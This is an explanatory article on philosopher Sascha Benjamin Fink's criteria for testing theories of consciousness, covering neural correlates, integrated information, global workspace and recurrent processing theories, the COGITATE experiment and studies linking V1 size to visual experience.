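# Sascha Benjamin Fink on what makes a theory of consciousness testable

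## Who Fink is and what he asks of any theory of consciousness

Sascha Benjamin Fink is a philosopher at the University of Erlangen-Nürnberg in Germany who studies how neuroscientists can test claims about consciousness. He is Director of Research at the university's Centre for Philosophy and AI Research, according to the centre's *Directorate* page, and was previously a junior professor of neurophilosophy at Magdeburg. His 2015 doctorate dealt with the foundations of a neuroscience of consciousness, and he set out most of his criteria for testing in two papers, from 2016 and 2024.

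Consciousness in these papers means phenomenal consciousness, the fact that seeing red or having a toothache feels like something to the person who has it. Only that person has direct access to the feeling. A researcher can record the brain of someone in pain in great detail but still has to infer the pain from a report, a wince or a pressed button. Fink says on his Magdeburg profile page, *PD Dr. Sascha Benjamin Fink*, that people often see this privacy as an obstacle to a science of consciousness, and he describes his own work as an attempt to lay foundations for getting around it.

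A well-known series of experiments illustrates how much depends on the indirect evidence. Nikos Logothetis and colleagues trained monkeys to press one bar when they saw one image and another bar when they saw a different one, for example horizontal and vertical stripes. They then showed horizontal stripes to one eye and vertical stripes to the other. Humans in this situation usually see the two patterns alternate, although the images stay the same, an effect known as binocular rivalry. In the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes, many cells tuned to vertical stripes kept firing while the monkey signalled "horizontal". In the inferior temporal cortex, much further along the visual pathway, almost all the active cells matched the pattern the monkey signalled.

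The philosopher David Chalmers (2000), in *What is a Neural Correlate of Consciousness?*, treats these results as suggestive evidence that conscious vision depends on the later area or on something beyond it. But the comparison works only if a bar press reveals what a monkey sees. Chalmers points out that no experiment can settle this kind of assumption, because interpreting the result would require another one. He thinks this problem is manageable, at least where humans can describe what they experience. Fink regards it as the core methodological problem of the field, and his criteria do not remove it.

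### Neural correlates of consciousness

Logothetis and colleagues were looking for a neural correlate of consciousness (NCC), which is brain activity that goes together with a conscious experience in a way that meets some stated condition. Stating that condition is difficult. Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, popularized the term in his 1994 book *The Astonishing Hypothesis*, where he hoped that scientists might come to say that "you perceive red if and only if certain neurons" behave in a certain way. Fink (2016), in *A Deeper Look at the "Neural Correlate of Consciousness"*, reads "if and only if" as making the activity both sufficient and necessary, so that you see red whenever those neurons behave in that way, and only then.

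Chalmers drops the requirement of necessity. He defines an NCC as a minimal neural system whose states map onto states of consciousness, so that a given state of the system is sufficient, under conditions C, for the corresponding conscious state. He requires only sufficiency because a brain might contain two systems that can each produce pain on their own. Neither would then be necessary for pain, yet both would look like correlates of it. Fink also requires only sufficiency, for the further reasons that patients sometimes regain an ability to experience after brain damage and that single neurons die without anyone noticing a difference. He adds that requiring necessity would rule out by definition that a silicon implant or an artificial system could support experience.

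The correlate must be minimal to be informative. Fink imagines hearing Wagner's Tristan chord at the opera in Bayreuth. The total state of his brain at that moment is enough for hearing the note f, but it is also enough for seeing Isolde's red dress and feeling the uncomfortable chair, and it may never occur again. Researchers want to find the smallest part of that activity that is enough for hearing the f.

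Finally, conditions C cover a normally functioning brain, including one that receives unusual images or limited direct stimulation. Chalmers excludes brains with lesions because almost any candidate would fail if a surgeon cut it off from the areas it works with. Most researchers have used this definition or a similar one, but Fink finds enough problems with it to propose a replacement.

### Three theories

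To turn a list of correlates into a theory, theorists try to say what the correlates have in common. Three of their answers matter most for Fink's criteria.

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed integrated information theory (IIT). He starts from experience, which is enormously varied yet always forms a single whole, and finds its physical counterpart in systems that generate more information as a whole than their parts generate separately. Φ (phi) measures this integrated information. In the versions of the theory up to 2009, which Fink discusses, a system is conscious if and only if its Φ is above zero. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include proponents of both theories, describes the current version of IIT in terms of a network's intrinsic ability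 to influence itself. IIT's proponents expect the maximum of Φ in a human brain to lie mainly towards the back of the cortex.

According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many of its systems at once. In the neuronal version, a late, sudden amplification, which proponents call ignition, spreads the information across a network of higher sensory, parietal and especially prefrontal areas. Ferrante and colleagues note that researchers can hardly test the mathematical or computational core of either theory directly, so their experiment compares the brain areas each side proposes.

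The neuroscientist Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory holds that conscious vision arises when later stages of the visual system feed signals back to earlier ones. The initial sweep of activity that an image sends forward through the system is unconscious. Some of the support comes from masking experiments. If a second image follows the first after about 40 milliseconds, the first still sets off its forward sweep, but the feedback fails and the viewer does not consciously see the first image. *The nature of blindsight*, a review, describes how Lamme applies the theory to blindsight, in which people with damage to V1 can respond to objects that they report not seeing. On his view, some forward processing bypasses the damage, but the feedback that would produce conscious vision is missing.

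In *The multiple generator hypothesis of consciousness*, Kirkeby-Hinrup, Fink and Overgaard (2025) suggest that the brain may produce consciousness in more than one way. They question the assumption, held by most researchers, that at most one theory of consciousness is right.

### What a general theory has to imply

Fink starts from dreams, hallucinations and binocular rivalry, in which a person's surroundings do not determine what they experience. Someone asleep in a dark room, for example, may see a beach. Brain activity may therefore be sufficient for at least some experiences, so Fink argues that anyone who offers a general theory of consciousness must be able to say something about that activity, at least in humans. If a theory implies that some activity is a neural correlate of consciousness (NCC) and the activity turns out not to go with experience, the theory loses credibility. If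 a theory fails to indicate any correlate that researchers could determine empirically, Fink concludes that it is "either false, incomplete, or unsatisfactory".

An incomplete theory can acquire its missing link to the brain later, and Fink does not call such a theory pseudoscience, the word that the signatories of a 2023 open letter applied to IIT. He also accepts theories about information or function rather than brains, as long as they imply something detectable in human brains. Detection is the hard part, and a theory that defines a precise quantity does not yet meet this requirement if nobody can measure or estimate that quantity in a living brain.

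Some philosophers would object to the starting point because they hold that experience depends on the body and the environment as well as the brain. On the strongest versions of this view, no single type of brain activity corresponds to a given type of experience. Fink accepts that nobody can rule this out in advance. He proposes searching the brain first and counting a long failure as evidence for their view, which seems reasonable, although it leaves open how long the search should last.

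He also insists that all theories must share one notion of an NCC and that none of them may define it. Otherwise, defenders of IIT could use "NCC" to mean the brain activity with the highest Φ, while workspace theorists could use it to mean any activity that takes part in the broadcast. Each theory would then be true of its own correlates by definition, so no recording could count against either, and the two camps would not disagree.

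"Neural correlate of consciousness" is a technical term, so researchers have to choose what it covers and can't rely on ordinary language to decide. Fink thinks they should choose based on what they want to use the result for. An anaesthetist who wants to stop a patient from waking during surgery needs brain activity that comes before the experience. A doctor who wants to know whether an unresponsive patient is currently conscious needs activity that occurs at the same time as the experience. Both can make this choice without first deciding between Tononi's theory and Lamme's.

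### Correlates as data and as hypotheses

Even when researchers share a notion of an NCC, they use the term for two different things, which Fink (2024) separates in *How-tests for consciousness and direct neurophenomenal structuralism*. An NCC can be data, meaning a correlation in a finite set of recordings, or a hypothesis, meaning a general claim that a certain type of brain event will always go with a certain type of experience, at least under some conditions.

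Research moves from one to the other in three stages. Researchers begin by collecting token-NCCs, each of which pairs a particular brain event in a particular person at a particular moment with the experience that the person had. (Chalmers had earlier objected that a single case cannot be a correlation at all, since a correlation holds over a range of cases. A token-NCC is better understood as one item of evidence for a correlation.)

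The researchers then look for features that the recorded brain events share, and propose that some of these features make a brain event a correlate of consciousness. Fink calls such a feature an NCC-maker. Some shared features, such as the colour of the tissue or its distance from the left eye, are implausible candidates. An area's connections or its role in processing are more plausible. If the proposal is right, the events with the NCC-maker make up a type-NCC, the general kind of brain event that always goes with that kind of experience. In the last stage, researchers find a new event with the proposed feature and check whether the experience comes with it.

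Fink has in mind hypotheses that come from neural data, as Lamme's did, and contrasts them with IIT, which came from reflection on experience. This contrast concerns the second stage, because once someone has named a detectable NCC-maker, the third stage is the same wherever the idea came from.

An invented example shows why only a hypothesis can fail. A laboratory plays very faint tones to a volunteer. On ten trials she reports hearing one, and each time the recording shows a burst of activity in her auditory cortex that lasts more than 200 milliseconds. Those ten pairings are data. A critic may suspect a loose electrode or a lucky guess, but a later trial cannot change what happened in the first ten. The researchers then propose that any such burst is sufficient for hearing a tone. On the eleventh trial the burst lasts 300 milliseconds, but the volunteer reports hearing nothing. This result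 counts against the hypothesis because the hypothesis also covered trials that nobody had yet run.

It is weakened but not refuted, because a defender can reply that the volunteer did hear the tone but forgot it before she could report it. Fink therefore writes of hypotheses gaining and losing credibility, and he admits that finding out whether the experience occurred may be the hardest methodological challenge.

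The ten pairings also fit many other hypotheses, such as ones about the strength of the burst or how far it spreads. Fink compares this to drawing numbers from a pot. After 1, 2, 3, 4 and 3, the guesses "all smaller than 5" and "all larger than 0" fit equally well. More thought about the same five numbers will not decide between them, but drawing a 7 next would rule out "all smaller than 5".

### Why prediction comes before explanation

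Fink gives two reasons why even a strong correlation is worth little on its own. The first is that in any finite set of measurements, almost any two variables will correlate to some degree, so a researcher who looks for a correlation with consciousness will find one. Scientists deal with this by reporting only correlations above some threshold, but the threshold is a convention that has varied over time and between fields, and some correlations that pass it still reflect no real connection.

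The other reason is that correlation is, in Fink's phrase, "metaphysically promiscuous". If a certain pattern of brain activity and the experience of pain always occur together, a materialist will hold that the pain is the brain activity. A dualist will hold that they are two distinct properties that accompany each other, and a follower of Leibniz may hold that mind and body run in parallel without affecting each other. All of them can accept the same data. Fink counts this as an advantage too, since scientists can study which brain events go with which experiences while philosophers argue about the relation between them. But researchers who hope to find the physical basis of consciousness need some further condition on their correlations.

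In 2009 the neuroscientists Anil Seth and Gerald Edelman called for explanatory correlates, which should be experimentally testable and should "account for key properties of conscious experience". Fink accepts this wording but takes "account for" to mean primarily "predict". He doubts that explanation can be required of every neural correlate of consciousness. If pain simply is a certain brain process, there may be no answer to why it is, just as there is no further answer to why water is H₂O. A strict demand for explanation would then disqualify the true correlate. False explanations are also common. Fink cites the philosopher Rick Grush, who in 2006 criticised Francisco Varela's and Dan Lloyd's proposals about the felt flow of time. Each proposal explains how the present moment seems to stretch a little into past and future, but each fails for other reasons to identify the proper correlate.

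Explanation and prediction also differ in timing, since researchers explain data they already have but must make a prediction before the relevant data are collected or analysed. Even the best explanation must be dropped if it does not fit the new data. Not every philosopher of science would put so much weight on timing. General relativity gained much of its early credit by explaining an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades. But Fink's argument does not depend on a general rule that new facts count for more than old ones. In his second stage, researchers choose the NCC-maker to fit the recordings they have, so its fit with those recordings is no surprise, and only new cases can show whether they chose well.

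Prediction also has a limit, which Fink illustrates with the *linea nigra*, the dark line that often appears on the abdomen during pregnancy. One can predict from the line that a birth will follow within months, but not what colour the baby's hair will be. Similarly, a neuroscientist might predict from a brain recording exactly when a person will have an experience without knowing what it will be like.

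## How rival theories can be tested against each other

Fink points out that testing one theory at a time, by checking each of its proposed neural correlates of consciousness (NCCs), is laborious. Such tests also rarely challenge the theory. Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025), in *Consciousness science*, cite a review in which only 15% of experiments challenged a theory and only 7% tested more than one.

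Fink thinks a crucial experiment may be more efficient. Its result supports one hypothesis and counts against its rival at the same time. For example, Aristotle held that heavy objects fall faster than light ones, and Galileo that all objects fall equally fast. If someone drops a heavy ball and a light one together, a result that supports one view counts against the other. Fink treats a hypothesis as allowing some ways the world could be and excluding others. Two hypotheses compete if each allows something that the other excludes. They must also be about the same type of experience, so a hypothesis about colour vision does not compete with one about hearing.

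### Why sufficient conditions do not compete

Chalmers's definition requires only that an NCC be sufficient for an experience. Fink argues that this rules out crucial experiments, because showing that one candidate is sufficient does not show that its rival is not. For example, Gouda is sufficient for serving cheese for dessert, but Stilton is too, so serving one does not show that the other would be insufficient.

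The same holds for IIT and Lamme's recurrent processing theory if each names only a sufficient condition. Suppose a network has integrated information but no recurrent processing. IIT would gain support if the network turned out to be conscious and lose support if it turned out to be unconscious. Neither result would affect Lamme's theory, because he would have claimed only that recurrent processing is sufficient for consciousness, not that consciousness requires it.

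Chalmers's definition of a neural correlate of consciousness (NCC) leaves out the part of Tononi's and Lamme's claims that brings them into conflict. Both theorists say which systems are unconscious as well as which are conscious. Many researchers also speak of "the" NCC, as if there were only one.

Knowing only what is sufficient for pain also causes trouble in medicine. An anaesthetist who finds a kind of activity that is sufficient for pain has evidence that the patient is in pain, but its absence doesn't show that the patient is not in pain, because some other activity might also produce it. Checking for every sufficient kind of activity would help, but nobody could know that the list was complete without knowing what is necessary for pain.

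Fink also objects that Chalmers identifies the NCC with a neural system rather than with what the system is doing. Someone who has never tasted jackfruit may have a system that could produce the taste, and would then have a correlate of an experience that never occurs. This problem is easier to fix, and Fink proposes treating the brain event as the correlate instead.

### Fink's replacement

Fink calls his alternative NCC2.0. It keeps Chalmers's condition for individual brain events and adds a stronger one for the type they belong to. An individual event need only be minimally sufficient for an experience, such as a pain. But all events of that type, and only those events, must share a feature or bundle of features that is naturally necessary for being an NCC of pain. "Naturally necessary" means that the laws of nature require the feature, although the definition of pain does not. Fink later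 calls this shared feature the NCC-maker.

Suppose that the NCC-maker for pain is recurrent processing. Two groups of neurons could each produce pain if both engage in recurrent processing. A silicon implant might also produce pain, because the condition applies only to neural events. But if a careful search finds no recurrent processing in a patient's brain, the anaesthetist has a reason to believe that the patient is not in pain. A theorist who proposes a different NCC-maker also contradicts Lamme.

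All this assumes that each type of experience corresponds to exactly one type of neural event, which Chalmers did not need to assume. Fink thinks this is likely but admits that it could be false, for instance if experience also depends on the body and surroundings. Or the right classification of brain events might exist but be too complicated for anyone to find. NCC2.0 states what a crucial experiment needs, but adopting the definition does not guarantee that brains meet it.

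Mckilliam (2024), in *A mechanistic alternative to minimal sufficiency as the guiding principle*, objects to the sufficiency requirement, which Fink keeps for individual events. Damage to the fusiform face area, a region towards the back of the brain, can impair the experience of faces, and electrical stimulation there can alter it. Yet nobody thinks the area would produce an experience of a face if a surgeon removed it and kept it active in a dish. Chalmers's conditions C partly meet this objection, since they presuppose a normally functioning brain. Mckilliam replies to such defences that treating the rest of the brain as background hides the main question of what makes an unconscious representation of a face conscious. He would rather look for difference-makers, which are things one could change to change the experience. On this approach, the prefrontal cortex could be part of the mechanism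 of consciousness without being strictly necessary for it.

### Three systems that divide IIT from recurrent processing theory

Fink illustrates a crucial experiment with the 2008 version of IIT, which still counted any Φ above zero as enough for consciousness. He describes three systems in which either Φ or recurrent processing occurs without the other.

One example is a feed-forward network, in which signals travel only from a lower level to a higher one. A neuron at the higher level fires only when all the neurons below it are active. According to the 2008 theory, adding neurons to the lower level raises Φ, so the network is conscious. According to Lamme's theory, the network is unconscious because it has no feedback connections.

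Another is a network that does have feedback connections and in which every neuron is active. Tononi calculated that its Φ in this state is zero, which makes it unconscious according to IIT. But it has recurrent processing, so it may be conscious according to Lamme's theory.

The last case is a brain that is completely inactive but could be revived. A silent neuron can carry information, for instance that a stimulus is absent, just as a 0 in a binary number carries as much information as a 1. An inactive brain may therefore have a Φ above zero and be conscious according to IIT. Lamme's theory implies that it is unconscious, because it processes nothing.

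Later versions of IIT change some of these conclusions. Version 3.0, from 2014, gives purely feed-forward networks a Φ of zero, which removes the first disagreement. The case of the fully active network still applies, but in a weaker form. Fink points to a similar system whose Φ is close to zero in version 3.0, and notes that parts of a system can have a Φ of exactly zero even when processing may be recurrent. He holds that the inactive brain can be conscious according to every version of IIT.

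The inactive brain makes the disagreement two-sided, because IIT can count it as conscious and Lamme cannot. If Φ above zero always required recurrent processing, IIT would be the narrower of the two hypotheses, and Fink would then have researchers check whether it holds.

But nobody can check independently whether any of these systems is conscious. Neither the networks nor an inactive brain can report anything. If a person revived from such a state remembered nothing, a defender of IIT could reply that an inactive brain stores no memories. Fink claims only that NCC2.0 removes a conceptual obstacle to comparing theories. His three systems show that the theories disagree, but they do not yet provide an experiment that could decide between them.

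### The COGITATE experiment

The COGITATE consortium avoided this difficulty by testing people who could clearly see what was in front of them. Its project was an adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of rival theories agree in advance on an experiment and on which results would count against each side. Supporters of IIT and of the neuronal version of global workspace theory settled the predictions with researchers who favoured neither, and the neutral researchers collected and analysed the data. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) set out the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*. The main results appeared in *Nature* in 2025, seven years after the project began.

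Ferrante and colleagues tested 256 people with three methods. For 120 people they used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which locates brain activity precisely, and for 102 they used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which tracks its timing. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls for medical reasons. Everyone saw faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, one at a time, for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The pictures varied in identity and in whether they faced left, right or forward. Participants had to press a button when they saw particular targets, such as a certain face or object. In blocks where the targets were faces or objects, the letters and letter-like shapes were irrelevant to the task, which helped the researchers separate activity related to seeing from activity related to the task.

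The two sides made different predictions about three questions:

| Question | IIT | Global workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where is information about what a person sees? | Mainly in the back of the cortex; adding prefrontal activity should not improve decoding | Also in the prefrontal cortex |
| What happens while the picture stays in view? | Activity at the back continues for as long as the experience | The prefrontal cortex responds briefly when the picture appears and again when it disappears |
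| Which areas synchronise? | Early visual areas and areas selective for faces or objects, throughout the experience | Those selective areas and the prefrontal cortex, briefly |

IIT passed the test of location. With the implanted electrodes, a computer classifier could tell faces from objects with over 95% accuracy using activity at the back of the brain, and about 70% using prefrontal activity, where guessing would give 50%. The agreed criteria also required the classifier to identify which way a picture was facing. It could do this from the back of the brain with fMRI, MEG and the electrodes, but not from the prefrontal cortex with fMRI or the electrodes. In the prefrontal MEG data it managed about 35%, barely above the 33% expected by chance, and signals from further back may have leaked in. Global workspace theory therefore met the criteria at most in the MEG data. The test mattered less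 for IIT, because both sides had agreed in advance that this prediction was not critical for it. Adding prefrontal activity did not improve the decoding, but that fits both theories, since a workspace that broadcasts information need not add any.

The predictions about duration separated the theories more clearly. Of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain, 25 recorded activity that lasted as long as the picture, and information about whether it was a face or an object also persisted. IIT passed this test, although information about which way a face was turned faded after half a second while the face was still in view. Global workspace theory predicted prefrontal responses both when a picture appeared and when it disappeared. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed both, though many responded when a picture appeared. Weak equipment is an unlikely explanation, because electrodes in visual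 areas did record both responses. The consortium regards the missing response to the picture's disappearance as the most serious challenge to global workspace theory, since the change from a picture to a blank screen is a clear change in experience. The MEG data, however, supported neither theory on this question.

Both theories failed on synchronisation by the measure chosen in advance. The researchers found only early, brief synchronisation between visual areas, whereas IIT predicted that it would last. Global workspace theory predicted synchronisation between the selective areas and the prefrontal cortex, and they found none of the predicted kind. An exploratory analysis with a different measure did find brief prefrontal connections of the kind that global workspace theory predicts, but the connections that IIT predicts were again too short. The lack of lasting synchronisation is the most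 direct challenge to IIT, though only 12 electrodes were in the relevant early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex.

Only the question about duration came close to a crucial experiment, with one theory passing and the other failing. Even there, the result does not support IIT alone, because some versions of recurrent processing theory also predict sustained activity at the back of the brain. Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner and left readers to weigh the evidence. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues have since planned tests of the same theories in monkeys and mice (*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, 2026). Animal studies can add recordings from single neurons, which COGITATE lacked, but the researchers will again have to infer from behaviour what the animals see.

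### What a necessity test can show

Fink (2024) calls adversarial collaborations like COGITATE "a leap forward for the field". He also notes that many of COGITATE's tests are necessity tests, which check whether a brain feature is present whenever the experience is. Ferrante and colleagues describe their approach similarly. Their participants saw the pictures clearly, and the researchers tested whether the predicted brain activity occurred.

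A failed necessity test counts only against someone who claims the feature is necessary. If workspace theorists had claimed only that a prefrontal response is sufficient for a change in experience, its absence when the picture disappeared would not have mattered, because something else could have produced the experience of the blank screen. Fink therefore points out that COGITATE already goes beyond Chalmers's definition by assuming, as NCC2.0 does, that all correlates share some necessary feature.

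Passing a necessity test is also weaker evidence than it may seem. Activity at the back of the brain lasted as long as the picture, but so did the picture's effect on the eyes. The experiment did not compare these trials with ones in which people failed to see the same pictures, so it cannot show whether the activity would also have occurred without the experience. Ferrante and colleagues accept that critics may say they tracked the processing of pictures rather than consciousness, but reply that their aim was to challenge the two theories, not to discover the NCC. This is a fair defence of treating failed predictions as evidence against the theories, but it does little to strengthen the support from successful ones.

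A theory fails a necessity test when researchers do not find something it requires, so gaps in coverage, such as having few electrodes in early visual areas, weaken the case against it.

### Could several theories be right?

NCC2.0 and crucial experiments both assume that rival theories cannot all be right about the same type of experience. The multiple generator hypothesis, which Kirkeby-Hinrup, Fink and colleagues proposed, drops this assumption. It distinguishes principles from generators. A principle is a way in which conscious states can come about, such as broadcasting information across the brain. A generator is a particular part of the brain that implements a principle. A mechanical clock and a digital one are different generators that work on the same principle, because a steady process drives the display in both. Heat, by contrast, can come about through several principles, including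 friction, combustion and metabolism.

Brains might therefore contain several generators that share one principle. For example, recurrent processing might produce visual experience in the visual system and auditory experience in the auditory system. Or there might be several principles, operating in one generator or in many. According to Kirkeby-Hinrup and colleagues, most theorists assume one principle and one generator.

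Several generators that share one principle would fit Fink's earlier proposal, since the principle could be the feature that all the correlates have in common. Crucial experiments could still compare principles, but comparing brain regions, as COGITATE mainly did, would be harder because activity at the back of the brain and activity in the prefrontal cortex might each be enough for experience.

It would be a bigger problem if several principles, such as broadcasting and recurrent processing, could each produce the same type of experience. The correlates of that experience might then have no single feature in common, and evidence for one theory would not necessarily count against the other. Fink considered something similar in 2016, suggesting that if two theories each turn out to be only partly right, researchers could look for a broader theory that includes both as special cases. Such a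 theory might reveal a common feature, but nothing guarantees that there is one.

Kirkeby-Hinrup and colleagues consider the search for a single correct theory reasonable, and they argue that pursuing it alongside their own approach covers more of the ways the world could be. But they say that if their hypothesis is true, researchers are wrong to conclude from evidence for one theory that its rivals are false. In effect, the conclusion drawn from a crucial experiment depends on an assumption that the experiment does not test. They recommend re-examining the COGITATE data with this in mind. The missing prefrontal response might then mean only that a different generator produced the experience of the blank screen.

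Kirkeby-Hinrup and colleagues' initial evidence is that every major theory has some experimental support. This is weak evidence, because experiments designed mostly to confirm theories would produce the same pattern even if only one theory were right. They also mention the usual explanation, that some of the supposed correlates merely precede or follow the real one. The theories may also be about different things. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* (Kirkeby-Hinrup, Stephens and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found at least 29 theories, each with its own working definition or conception of consciousness. Theories that explain different things can all be right without the brain having several ways to produce the same thing, and they would not meet Fink's first condition for competing.

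The hypothesis also makes it easier to excuse a theory that fails a necessity test, since its defenders can always suggest that another generator produced the experience. They can't use this excuse when the proposed feature is present and the experience is absent, because the feature is then not sufficient, however many other generators there are. Fink concentrates on tests of sufficiency in his 2024 paper.

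## Four kinds of test and why Fink prefers one of them

In a sufficiency test, researchers predict an experience from a proposed NCC-maker and check whether the experience occurs. Fink sorts these tests into four kinds by what they predict. He argues that How-Tests, which predict how an experience feels, have the fewest problems.

| Test | Prediction from a brain feature F | Fink's example |
|---|---|---|
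| Which-Test | An organism capable of brain events with F is capable of conscious experience | Whether fish feel pain |
| When-Test | An organism whose brain is in a state with F at a certain time is conscious at that time | Dreaming and anaesthesia |
| What-Test | An organism in such a state is conscious of a particular thing | Predicting dream content from brain scans |
| How-Test | An organism in such a state has an experience that feels a particular way | Size illusions and binocular rivalry |

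### Which creatures are conscious, and when

Fish have no cortex. If consciousness requires loops of activity between the cortex and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, then fish cannot feel pain. If local recurrent processing is enough, as Lamme holds, they might. Fink concludes that knowing whether fish feel pain would help decide between the two hypotheses. But the example tests necessity as well as sufficiency, since pain in fish would count against the first hypothesis only if its defenders claim that the loops are necessary.

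The bigger problem is that nobody can observe the pain. Researchers rely on indicators calibrated on healthy adult humans, and Fink trusts these less the more a creature differs from them. He also appeals to the philosopher Ned Block's distinction between access and phenomenal consciousness. A state is access conscious if other parts of the brain can use it, for instance to guide action, whether or not it is also phenomenally conscious, that is, felt. Behaviour shows at most that an animal has access to some information. If either kind of consciousness can occur without the other, a fish might react to injury in every expected way and feel nothing, or feel a pain that has no measurable effect.

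Testing AI is harder still, because someone could probably game any indicator. Verdicts on AI consciousness also remain contested. In 2026 Seth, Block and Tononi argued in *Nature* that silicon-based AI is unlikely to become conscious, however intelligent it is. In *Unconscious by default* (2026), the neuroscientist Steve Fleming objected that they count every measurable capacity as intelligence and so rule out AI consciousness by argument instead of experiment.

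When-Tests study adult humans, so they avoid creatures whose consciousness is in doubt. But it is hard to identify times when adults are unconscious. Researchers once thought that people dream during rapid eye movement (REM) sleep and are unconscious for the rest of their sleep, so comparing the two might have revealed what makes brain activity conscious. They had linked dreams with REM sleep mainly because people woken from it reported dreams most often and in the most detail. Later studies found dreams in other sleep phases too, so a researcher who relied on the old division might have been comparing one conscious state with another.

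Anaesthesia raises the same difficulty. Several common anaesthetics block the NMDA receptor, a molecule that helps neurons receive signals. Fink reads work by Hans Flohr as suggesting that conscious brain events have the functioning of this receptor in common. Testing this would require knowing that anaesthetised patients are unconscious. Most anaesthetic mixtures stop patients from moving and forming memories, so a conscious patient could not signal during the operation or report anything afterwards. Fink mentions anaesthesiologists who tried drugs of this kind on themselves and described what they had experienced. He writes that an extreme conclusion would be that people never lose phenomenal consciousness, only access to it.

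### What a person is conscious of

What-Tests are meant for cases where nobody doubts that the person is conscious. Fink admits that his main example does not quite fit, because it concerns dreams. In 2013 Tomoyasu Horikawa and colleagues used fMRI data to train a pattern classifier, a program that learns to sort data into categories. Combined with a network of word meanings, the classifier predicted the content of people's dream reports.

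A failed What-Test does not show which assumption to give up. Suppose a hypothesis implies that a sleeper is dreaming of a house, but she reports dreaming of a car. The hypothesis about what makes content conscious may be wrong, but the researchers may also be wrong about where the brain carries information about houses, or about what makes a brain event represent a house.

Philosophers disagree especially about what determines content. According to some theories, it depends partly on things outside the head, such as the evolutionary history of the species. The same brain event could then have different contents in different circumstances, and no brain recording would be enough to predict them. If content depends only on what is inside the head, the brain may be enough to determine it, but researchers must rely on the person to tell them what it is, and people can't always do so. Someone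 who has taken a psychedelic drug may be able to draw what they see without knowing what it represents, and someone with aphasia may have a dream but be unable to describe it.

Fink also points out that very different physical systems can carry the same content. A human, a squid and a robot, for example, may all represent danger. Horikawa and colleagues had to train their classifier separately for each person, which Fink attributes to the lack of a neural theory precise enough to predict content across people.

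### How an experience feels

The same circle can look slightly larger to one person than to another. Both people are conscious of the same thing, but the phenomenal character of their experience differs. A How-Test predicts such differences in experience from differences between people's brains. Fink's examples are three studies of early visual areas, mainly V1, which contains a map of the visual field.

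Schwarzkopf, Song and Rees (2010), in *The surface area of human V1 predicts the subjective experience*, studied two illusions in 30 people. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two identical circles seem to differ in size because of the circles around them. In the Ponzo illusion, a background with depth makes identical objects seem to differ in size. The researchers measured the strength of each illusion by the ratio of sizes at which two objects looked equal to the person. They also mapped each person's V1 with fMRI. V1 varies about threefold in area between people, and those with a smaller V1 experienced both illusions significantly more strongly. The areas of V2 and V3, the next two regions of visual cortex, had only weak and non-significant correlations with illusion strength. The strengths of the two illusions were not significantly correlated (r = 0.24), so a general tendency to fall for illusions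 is an unlikely explanation.

The other two studies used binocular rivalry, presenting a different ring-shaped pattern to each eye. When one image replaces the other in experience, the change often starts in one place and spreads across the visual field as a travelling wave. A brief increase in contrast at one point on the unseen pattern made it visible there, and participants pressed a button when the change reached a marked point further round the ring.

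Genç, Bergmann and colleagues (2011), in *Callosal connections of primary visual cortex predict the spatial spreading*, tested 19 people with waves that crossed from one half of the visual field to the other. Each half of the brain handles the opposite half of the visual field, so information about these waves has to pass between the two halves of the brain. The researchers compared each person's extra delay with a measure of how water diffuses in the fibres that link the left and right V1. The correlation was strong (r = −0.72), while those for V2 and V3 were not significant. But this is the weakest of the three results. The average delay was only 53 milliseconds, which was not significantly different from zero, and only eight people showed a delay in both sessions. Removing the most influential participant reduced the correlation to −0.50.

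In *Surface Area of Early Visual Cortex Predicts Individual Speed of Traveling Waves* (2015), Genç, Bergmann and colleagues tested 27 people, including some from the earlier study, with waves that stayed in one half of the visual field. The waves took longer in people with a larger V1 (r = 0.67). Fink explains that if signals spread through every brain at about the same speed, they take longer to cross a larger V1. The same reasoning fits the illusions, because a larger V1 represents neighbouring circles further apart, so they should interfere less with each other.

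The wave result is not specific to V1, however, because the correlation with V2 was equally strong, although the one with V3 was only 0.10. The correlation with V1 also fell to 0.12 when the researchers estimated the area of the whole of V1 from the folds of the cortex instead of mapping its responses. They concluded that the part of V1 representing the centre of the visual field probably matters most.

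Later work supports the illusion result better than the wave result. Schwarzkopf and Rees (2013), in *Subjective Size Perception Depends on Central Visual Cortical Magnification in Human V1*, tested large and small surrounding circles separately and again found that the strength of the Ebbinghaus illusion correlated with the mapped area of V1. The area estimated from anatomy again showed no correlation. The wave studies seem to lack a direct replication. Yamashiro, Yamamoto and colleagues (2013), in *Activity in early visual areas predicts interindividual differences in binocular rivalry dynamics*, support the broader claim that early visual areas influence individual differences in rivalry. But Yan, Qian and Zhang, in *Recurrent processes synchronize local competitions into coherent perception in binocular rivalry*, found that how well different parts of the visual field switch together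 depends on awareness and attention and not on cortical distance. They measured synchronisation, not wave speed, so their finding is compatible with the wave result, though it makes an explanation based on distance alone less convincing.

### Why the brain has to mirror experience

We can infer something about a person's experience from their larger V1 only if differences between brains correspond in some orderly way to differences between experiences. In *A structural constraint on neural correlates of consciousness*, Fink, Kob and Lyre (2021) make this requirement a condition on neural correlates. Under their structural similarity constraint, brain activity is the proper correlate of a range of experiences only if it preserves the structure of that range.

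For colour, the structure includes relations such as orange looking more like red than like green. The activity that correlates with seeing colours must therefore have matching relations of similarity. They illustrate this with a 2009 fMRI study by Gijs Brouwer and David Heeger. Activity in V1 carried enough information for a classifier to identify colours, but the similarities between colours appeared more clearly in later areas, especially V4. Under the constraint, V4 is therefore the better candidate for the correlate of colour experience.

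The constraint requires every relation among experiences to have a counterpart in the brain, but the brain can contain many relations that have no counterpart in experience.

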